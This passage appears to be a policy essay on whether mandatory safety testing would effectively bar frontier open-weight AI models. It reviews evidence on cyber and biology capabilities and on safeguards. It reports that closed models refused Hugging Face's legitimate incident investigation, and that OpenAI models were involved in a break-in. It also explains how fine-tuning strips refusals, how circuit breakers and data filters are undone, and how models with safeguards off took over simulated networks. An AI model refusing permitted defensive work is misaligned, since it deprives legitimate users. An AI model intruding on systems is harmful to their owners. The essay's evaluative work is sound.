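A more workable test would estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail in actual use, how many people could exploit the failure, and for how long. Closed models would often do better on this test without favouritism, because their developers can fix a jailbreak for everyone, while a modified copy of an open model keeps working. But a closed developer with careless security could fail the test. Premise 2 therefore holds if officials judge closed models by how their safeguards perform in practice rather than by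 what their developers promise.

MacCarthy argues that safeguards are worth including even if they can be removed. He is right, because they stop casual misuse and accidental harm. But his position is incomplete, because it does not settle whether a model should pass his review if it is safe only with its safeguards in place. If it should, premise 2 is false and many capable open models would pass. If it should not, the review might exclude all of them, although he calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea". The law would have to answer this question before anyone could predict its effect.

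Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, objects to testing the weights at all. In *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that users would create thousands of variants of an open model, so a government test of the original "could become obsolete within days" while giving users false confidence. He would instead test high-risk systems as they run, with their tools, permissions and network access. This would work well for a bank or a power company, but a criminal with a private copy would not take part. If variants are the danger, the lab also has reason to test likely modifications before release, as premise 2 requires.

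### When open models will reach the danger line

Open models are becoming more capable, and people disagree about when they will become too dangerous to publish without reliable safeguards. They also disagree about who should decide what counts as too dangerous.

An open model would have matched Mythos's hacking abilities roughly between August and November 2026. Anthropic warned about those abilities in April, and AISI found that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in offensive cyber skills. A September report from Mozilla put the general gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A gap of that length would also suggest an early date.

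The projection is weak, though, because an average lag is a poor guide to when others will match a model that was unusually strong for its time. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models on general benchmarks but not in cyber abilities. Alexander and Lambert offer no measurements to support their expectations of "within a year" and six months. Still, these dates are early enough that a law taking effect in 2028 would probably have to deal with open models at least as capable as Mythos was in April.

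Whether officials would call such a model dangerous depends on the legal standard. Law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that the case for restricting weights becomes much stronger once models consistently exceed human experts at offensive security. SB 1047 would have set the threshold at $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks, half the $1 billion in Anthropic's October draft. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI labs had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

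Even a precise figure can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose criminals used a published model in a thousand attacks that each cost the victim $2 million. The attacks would cost $2 billion in total, but none would come close to $1 billion alone. If the law added up the losses, officials could block an open model for making ordinary crime cheaper; otherwise, they would have to show that the model could cause a single $1 billion disaster. Anthropic's draft also requires the danger to be imminent, which is difficult to prove about a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

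Premise 3 is therefore plausible if the threshold is low or vague, and uncertain if the law follows Anthropic's draft. This weakens the claim that Anthropic's proposals would soon exclude every frontier open model, because a government that had to prove its case under a $1 billion standard might lose against most of them.

### What the argument needs from safeguards

For the argument to work, Premise 4 only has to mean that the people officials worry about have the resources to remove the available safeguards, not that every safeguard fails against every attacker. A safeguard that a terrorist group could remove in an afternoon for $50 would provide almost no protection. But if removing it took specialist staff and as much computing power as training a new model, publishing the weights would give the group little that it could not otherwise get.

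How strong a safeguard needs to be also depends on the danger. Stopping 99% of would-be attackers might be enough for credit-card fraud, where harm grows with the number of criminals, but it might not be for a pandemic virus, where one successful attack could kill millions. An open model could therefore pass the cyber part of a test and fail the biological part.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data instead of relying on refusals, so that the model learns less that could be misused. Such a model might pass even when testers fine-tune it to obey every request. This would avoid premise 3 rather than refute premise 4, because the model would lack the dangerous ability with or without safeguards. Filtering is harder for hacking than for virology, since a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults will tend to be good at exploiting them.

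The thousands of modified models on Hugging Face show that people can remove the safeguards developers have commonly used, but not whether they can remove safeguards designed to resist removal, which researchers have tested separately. Premise 4 also refers to what is available today, so it could be true when Congress passes a testing law and false two years later.

### Regulatory capture and the interests on each side

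Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking it by using fear of AI to obtain rules that Anthropic could satisfy more easily than start-ups and open-model developers. Stout (2026) makes the same case in economic terms in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, arguing that a ban on open models would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat" and shield them from the consequences of their own poor security. He would rather hold companies responsible for policing access to their hosted services. Stout is writing about bans and export controls, but a testing law that blocked every strong open model would protect closed developers in much the same way.

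Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. According to Kahn, he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" and still deal with their particular risks. Mishcon de Reya considers the exemption for less capable models a genuine answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but does not think AI labs should set the threshold alone. The exemption addresses the cost of compliance, which would otherwise fall hardest on small laboratories. It does not help a company whose business depends on publishing a frontier model, because that company would be above the threshold and its difficulty would be passing the test, not paying for compliance.

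Regulatory capture does not fully explain Anthropic's record. Axios reported in July that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months and allowing the state to sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI had endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that mainly wanted to stop open competitors would be unlikely to propose a $1 billion danger line and a hearing before a judge. Those terms make more sense for a company that a letter from Commerce had forced to switch off its own models, since they would protect both Anthropic and open developers from another such letter.

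Still, Anthropic would benefit commercially if strong open models disappeared. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thought many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held". But he said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper rivals, particularly as they sought money from stock-market investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November.

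The people who oppose testing open models have interests at stake too. MacCarthy attributes the exemption in the August framework partly to a campaign by the Little Tech Association and Nvidia, whose chips run open models. Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to publish open models, asked the government in June for exemptions based on capability. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Lambert sells subscriptions to a newsletter widely read by people who build open models.

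These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, especially about facts that only the companies know, such as what an unreleased model can do. They do not determine whether any of the four premises is true. A law could reduce the problem by having independent evaluators set and run the tests, publishing the method, and giving open developers the same chance to appeal as closed ones.

### What kind of ban this would be

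A ten-tonne weight limit on a bridge applies to every vehicle. Cars and small lorries can cross, but large lorries need another route. Calling the limit a ban on lorries would be misleading, but a haulage company whose lorries all weigh 20 tonnes would be right to say that it could not use the bridge.

If the four premises hold, a testing law would work similarly. It would be a de jure ban on releasing any model that failed the test, and a de facto ban on open release above the danger line, because no open developer could pass. Small and mid-sized open models would remain legal, including many that businesses and researchers adapt for everyday work. "A ban on a dangerous subset" is therefore the most accurate description of the law when it first takes effect, provided that officials draw the line according to danger. If they instead used a low training-compute threshold as a proxy for danger,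 the law would also ban harmless models.

The effect would grow over time if the line stayed fixed and safeguards did not improve, because the best legal open model would stay near the line while closed models advanced. After two years, open models would be more than two years behind closed ones, compared with the four to six months Epoch estimated in 2026. Developers could still improve an open model in harmless ways, but making it better at programming in general would tend to make it better at hacking too. For people who want open models because they are nearly as good as closed ones, the law would by then have much the same effect as a ban on open weights.

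The exclusion would be temporary only if something could realistically end it. Researchers might develop a safeguard that survived attempts to remove it, or defenders might become prepared enough that the same abilities posed less danger. Developers would then need a right to have officials retest their models against current evidence, or the exclusion could outlast the facts that justified it. Under a marginal-risk standard, the publication of similar weights abroad might also end the exclusion, but only because the danger had already spread.

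How much the exclusion would improve safety depends partly on China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market, as would Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. He argues that the government could reach the platforms and cloud companies through which most people obtain large models, and that dealing with foreign hosts would take agreements with other countries. Until those agreements exist, an American testing law would constrain American open developers most, even though the strongest open models come from China.

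Amodei's statement that Anthropic does not advocate a ban on open-weight models "as a category" is consistent with this argument, because someone can sincerely oppose banning the category and still support a test that no frontier open model could currently pass. Alexander's advice about admitting incidental damage applies to supporters of mandatory testing who believe premises 2 to 4. They should tell open developers that the law would probably stop their most capable releases, and explain what would allow those releases to resume.

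## What safety research shows about open-weight risk and safeguards

A mandatory test would exclude capable open models only if those models were dangerous without their safeguards and no safeguard could survive release. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly on models that are older or much smaller than those available for download in December 2026. The evidence on hacking is the strongest, because researchers can safely have a model attack a simulated network. The evidence on biological weapons is indirect, because nobody can safely run a conclusive experiment.

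### How well open models can hack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. The institute compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American ones.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest normally require ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

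The models then attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours to break through. The attack has 32 steps, and each model's score was the average number it completed over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, and the headline range understates that lag.

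AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model with the hacking skill for the next step can still stall if it plans badly over many hours. The networks also had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which a determined attacker might do.

The open models were cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would not help if the model got stuck at the same step each time. Refusals hardly hindered the tests.

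In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The lag is now shorter, so defenders have less time to prepare. That supports tighter restrictions on any open model that would be the first to reach a dangerous level, but not blocking an American model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which anyone can already download.

The July comparison is a poor guide to open models at the end of the year because Kimi K3 came out too late to be included. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in July in which K3 trailed the newest closed models but beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive work without refusing, as The Decoder noted. Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*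 took that figure from a different index, so it does not establish that the gap has widened again.

The leading closed models have also become much more capable since July. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed. Unlike the earlier network, this one had no route that AISI had deliberately left open. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

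OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against such projections because its July result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat even the jump that closed models made in April. Still, the December result is a reason to have rules ready for the next generation of open models, though it is not evidence that the current generation is equally dangerous.

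### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The fear about biology is that a model could give an untrained person the skills to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to chatbots and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

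Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely (95% confidence interval).

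Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks (69%, compared with 55% of the internet group), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

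The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required reading genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Beginners may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Work at a computer seems to be different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training who used language models performed at or above expert level. High scores on written tests therefore do not translate directly into laboratory skill.

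The laboratory trial used only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. This makes the trial more relevant to open models, since anyone who runs one privately can do so without such filters. Open models generally lag closed ones by four to six months, so they probably reached the level of the trial's models around the end of 2025. The trial's result weakly supports leaving open models of that generation unrestricted.

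The trial provides little reassurance about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out more than a year after it ended. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and specialised tools can now plan experiments and check sequences. The trial also excluded people with real training, who might gain more from a model because they can judge its answers. In one respect, the trial made the work too easy, because participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

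### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can test for the worst case by making its model as dangerous as it can before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open model whose release it had delayed for safety testing. Its researchers fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models.

The modified copies of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

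The assessment supports looser treatment of gpt-oss and shows that a fairly capable open model can pass a test that did not count its safeguards. But OpenAI set the danger level, ran the tests itself, and had a commercial interest in the result. The model also passed because its capabilities were limited, so the result does not help a developer whose model is as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### A defender's use of an open model

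Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model in July 2026 because closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models. The investigation required showing a model real attack commands and malicious code, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial services' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face ran the open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished an analysis of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, as SC Media reported.

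Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. A closed developer could have solved the first problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model, but keeping the data inside the company would have been harder because a hosted service has to receive data to analyse it.

This case supports looser restrictions on models at the level of GLM-5.2. It is an especially good argument against banning the commercial use of Chinese models, because a ban would have taken a useful tool from the victim without affecting the attacker. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, so defenders can evidently do some of this work without the best model.

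Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it had a reason to publicise the story. OpenAI had no such reason, but it confirmed that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models for the investigation when the two security teams made contact. The attackers were closed models, however, so the incident doesn't show how often criminals use open ones. To judge whether open models help or harm security overall, researchers would have to count both the attacks they made possible and the attacks they helped to stop, and ask what attackers and defenders would have used instead.

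AISI's comparison is more systematic evidence, and it supports keeping the strongest models closed at first. Defenders who can use the best closed models have several months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. They lose this advantage if the closed services refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face.

Open weights also help safety researchers. AISI notes that some of its research requires access to a model's weights, and outside researchers could not have run most of the safeguard experiments described below using only a hosted service.

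### Safeguards added at the end of training

Fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Most developers add this tendency after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text. This later training appears to change whether the model uses the information it learned, but not to remove that information.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it harder to restore an unwanted ability that the developer has removed from a model. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker during training, repeatedly trying to bring back the ability and adjusting the weights so that the attempts fail. TAR, a well-known method of this type, looked promising when it was first published. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later groups found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse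 at unrelated tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues tested another method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a dangerous topic comes up. It worked well against cleverly worded requests, but quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. A company that trained such a model further on its own documents could disable the safeguard without noticing.

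These methods are hard to compare because each research group chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and introduces a common set of nine attacks, which it tests on 21 open models. Until developers use a shared test of this kind, a regulator should give little weight to a developer's claim that its safeguard resists tampering. Present evidence on safeguards added late in training supports tighter restrictions on any open model that would be dangerous without them.

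### Removing dangerous text before training

Data filtering relies on the idea that if a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. Filtering is difficult because the training text runs to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, used a quick filter followed by a more careful one. A program searched every document for words associated with dangerous biology and accepted the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then checked the rest and discarded those that seemed dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded everything the word search had flagged.

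"Deep Ignorance" describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons and one trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about that biology, and their scores in other subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after initial training. Further training on harmless text did not undo the effect of filtering.

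A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone includes in a request. Circuit breaking helped with this, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than apart. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The danger from supplied information is limited, since a person who already has the right documents gains less from a model that can read them.

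The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with deliberately false information. This failed, and often left the model with more knowledge of the subject than filtering alone did.

The models in this study were far weaker than any that worry governments. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a four-option test, and they did not turn the models into chatbots. The questions covered harmless topics related to weapons, so a low score is only a rough sign that a model could not help someone build a weapon.

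### What later studies of filtering found

Ten thousand training steps is less protection than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged, someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filter at less than $100 for someone with suitable data.

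Data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and an attacker might need rarer expertise to assemble a truly dangerous one. No one knows how good the attacker's data would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80, even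 in the largest model.

The study by Maiwald and colleagues is the closest thing to a failed replication of *Deep Ignorance*. It confirmed that filtering removes the intended ability and little else. The two studies differ on how long the protection lasts, partly because most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and used a single design. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), an earlier study of a model that learns from DNA, likewise found that filtering did not always resist tampering.

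Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering weakened the targeted abilities more in larger language models than in smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in protein models, and found that the cost of restoring the lost ability rose three to six times when the model became almost five times larger. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring the ability in a model of 300 billion parameters would take about $8,000 of computing, which would discourage many individuals but few organised groups. This figure is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates from protein models to language models and to a size a hundred times that of the largest model tested.

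*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a habit such as toxic language. A model must have read about virology to answer questions on it, but it can become abusive without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches the same conclusion and adds that filtering is difficult to apply to very large collections of text because of its errors and cost.

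The filtering results support somewhat looser restrictions on open models whose main danger is biological if officials are mostly worried about people with little skill or data, and tighter restrictions if they are worried about a trained group.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

With filtering, a developer must choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without it, or pay to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both from a single training run. Dario Amodei mentioned this research, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in July as a possible way to make open models safer.

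A method called GRAM adds a small extra part to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model learns from a text on virology, training mainly changes the virology part and often leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After training, the developer can delete that part. It could then publish the remaining weights and offer the complete model only to approved laboratories through a hosted service.

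In the most realistic experiment, the researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialist kind of programming. Deleting the part of a model that held a subject removed that knowledge almost as thoroughly as filtering it out of the training data would have, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore by retraining. With a rival method designed to erase knowledge after training, the model recovered nearly everything on the same test.

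GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no topic label. This matters because a developer will never label its data perfectly. Filtering lets an unlabelled virology text into the general model's training data, while GRAM directs much of what the model learns from that text into a removable part.

The researchers repeated the comparison with filtering on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Relative to unrestricted models of the same size, both methods reduced capability in the forbidden subject more for larger models, but the larger models were still more capable in that subject than the smaller ones. A government worried about a fixed level of danger would care about this absolute capability.

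Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and have not yet worked out how to make a GRAM model follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is "not sure it ever will be" ready to do so. Because GRAM performs about as well as filtering, it probably shares filtering's weakness against an attacker with good data. The results are a reason to review restrictions as the research develops, but they are too preliminary to justify relaxing them.

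### Whether any safeguard survives release

There is strong evidence that refusals and other safeguards that developers add late do not reliably survive attempts to remove them. Most published models depend on these safeguards.

The premise probably holds for hacking under every method described here, because hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming. GRAM could separate cybersecurity from general text, but an 800-million-parameter model is too weak at programming to show whether a model can be good at programming and still be poor at hacking.

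In biology, whether the premise holds depends on the attacker. Someone with no specialised data and little knowledge of machine learning would struggle to restore what a good filter had removed. A group with both the data and the knowledge could do it cheaply in every model that researchers have tried, so the premise holds for that group. Filtering is most effective at stopping beginners, and Hong and colleagues' trial found that beginners gained little from the models of 2025 anyway.

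The largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion. The trend with size suggests that filtering might protect a model that large much better, but a more capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from the remaining text. To find out, a developer would have to train a frontier model on filtered text and let outside experts with good data try to restore the missing knowledge before the model is published.

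## How restrictions can be tied to new evidence

Evidence about open models goes out of date quickly. The laboratory trial of beginners in biology used models from mid-2025, and AISI's July 2026 comparison of hacking skills did not include Kimi K3, which came out the same month. A restriction based on such evidence will sooner or later be too strict or too loose, and whether it is then corrected depends on who has to act to change it.

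A legislature can change a statute only by passing another one, unless the statute expires on a set date or lets an agency update parts of it. If legislators do nothing, the rule stays, even when everyone agrees that the facts behind it have changed. Officials, however, can drop an informal practice immediately. The Commerce Department's licence requirement for two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, and the exemption for open models in the August framework could end just as quickly.

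Informal restrictions can also outlast their reasons, because nobody has to justify them. Europe never formally adopted its moratorium on modified crops, so no text set an end date or required a review. An American company that drops Chinese models because of a Treasury threat may not reconsider for years, because no date or official notice will prompt it to. Agency regulations fall in between. Commerce stopped enforcing the January 2025 export rule within four months but was still trying to repeal it more than a year later.

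### The burden of proof while evidence is missing

When there is not enough evidence to show whether a model is safe or dangerous, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The developer cannot publish the weights if it has to show that the model is safe, but it can if the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

For example, the biology trial's result was too imprecise to settle the question either way. A developer required to rule out a doubling of the success rate could not have done so with this result, and a government required to prove any increase would also have failed, so the default under either rule would have stayed in place.

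The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they can delay publishing a model's weights but can't take them back afterward. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, and warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advice published in July 2024 by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, put the burden of justifying restrictions on the government. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It recommended leaving release unrestricted, partly because a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence. Withholding a model also keeps the choice open only until someone abroad publishes a similar one, which has usually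 taken a few months in 2026.

A law can also shift the burden from the developer to the government over time. The American AI Security Act would make a developer wait for the government's review before publishing, but would let it publish if officials missed their deadline.

### Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that this work might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to propose safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, turned the proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter laboratory containment for experiments that seemed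 riskier and prohibited some altogether.

At first, only researchers with NIH funding had to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. Other federal agencies then applied the guidelines to the work they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress.

The recombinant DNA guidelines needed revision within six months, according to Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection. Those experts had a better sense of how unlikely E. coli K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was to become an epidemic pathogen.

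But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines. Its advisory committee began a revision in January 1977 and proposed a new text that September. NIH held a two-day hearing in December, its parent department reviewed the text, and officials published another draft in July 1978. After another hearing and 170 letters, the new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Meanwhile, NIH also had to prepare an environmental impact statement and defend itself against two lawsuits. Fredrickson describes the rules as "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

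The 1979 guidelines included a procedure for amending them. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee, which discussed it in public, and the director then decided whether to adopt it. The committee also gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. It relaxed containment again in November. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines, after representatives of the local safety committees wrote to ask for changes. The scientists Allen Campbell and David Baltimore proposed making all of the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and NIH adopted it in April 1982.

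Expert advice and years of experience persuaded officials that they had overestimated the danger, and researchers who disliked the paperwork kept pressing for looser rules. NIH could also relax the rules more easily because Congress had not written them into law. A statute with fixed containment levels would have needed an amendment each time NIH wanted to lower them. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, with proposals that ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping the research until someone had assessed the risks, but none reached a vote of either house.

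The precedent applies imperfectly to publishing weights. NIH could relax its rules a little, watch what happened, and tighten them again because the organisms stayed in laboratories. The closest equivalent to publishing weights was deliberately releasing an engineered organism into the environment, which the 1976 guidelines did not allow. E. coli K-12 also stayed much the same from year to year, so safe experience with it was informative about the next experiment. A few uneventful months with one open model are weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Finally, the main worry in the 1970s was an accident, whereas the worry about open weights is largely about people who intend harm and may wait for a more capable model.

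The amendment procedure is the part of the NIH example that transfers best. NIH lost more than two years because it had no such procedure in 1976, and a government that restricts open models could avoid that delay by including one from the start. Officials can also gather some evidence in a contained setting by having testers remove a model's safeguards before anyone publishes it.

### Encryption exports, 1996 to 2000

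Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the mid-1990s the State Department still treated most encryption software as a munition, and American companies could easily export only weak products, generally with 40-bit keys.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more flexible export system. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to developing "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF showed that 56-bit keys gave little protection by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in about 56 hours. At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would have taken about three seconds.

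Later that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed banks and some other industries abroad to buy stronger ones. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also replaced the licence requirement for publishing encryption source code online with a requirement to notify the government, which anyone could meet.

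This evidence showed that the permitted products were weak and that the controls were expensive for American companies, whose foreign competitors already sold strong encryption. It did not show that strong encryption was harmless, and law-enforcement agencies still warned that criminals would use it. Online shops and banks needed better security, many members of Congress supported a bill to loosen the controls, and the Bernstein panel had ruled against the licensing scheme in May 1999. These pressures all favored looser controls, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

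Nobody can recall encryption code once it is published, so in this respect it resembles model weights more closely than laboratory bacteria do. But encryption mostly protects its users, and officials feared losing the ability to read messages, whereas some open models might help people kill. The availability of similar products abroad is a good reason to stop blocking an American model that adds nothing new, but not a reason to publish one that would be the first to reach a dangerous level.

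### The NTIA plan and what replaced it

In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks of open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. For each risk, officials would keep a measurable indicator, a threshold and a list of possible responses. They might decide against restricting weights if the harm was easier to stop at a later step.

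Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called this gap the "policymaking runway", and wanted the government to encourage audits of the strongest closed models, or require them where it had the authority. It noted that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model. Epoch's and AISI's estimates of the gap give a government roughly four to seven months to act. An agency could adopt a new rule in that time using something like the 1979 DNA procedure, which required 30 days' notice, but a legislature starting from nothing probably could not.

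NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. The government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and monitoring would be costly for companies too. A threshold could also miss real harm, since people were already making sexual images of children with open models that had far fewer than the 10 billion parameters the government used to define a model of concern.

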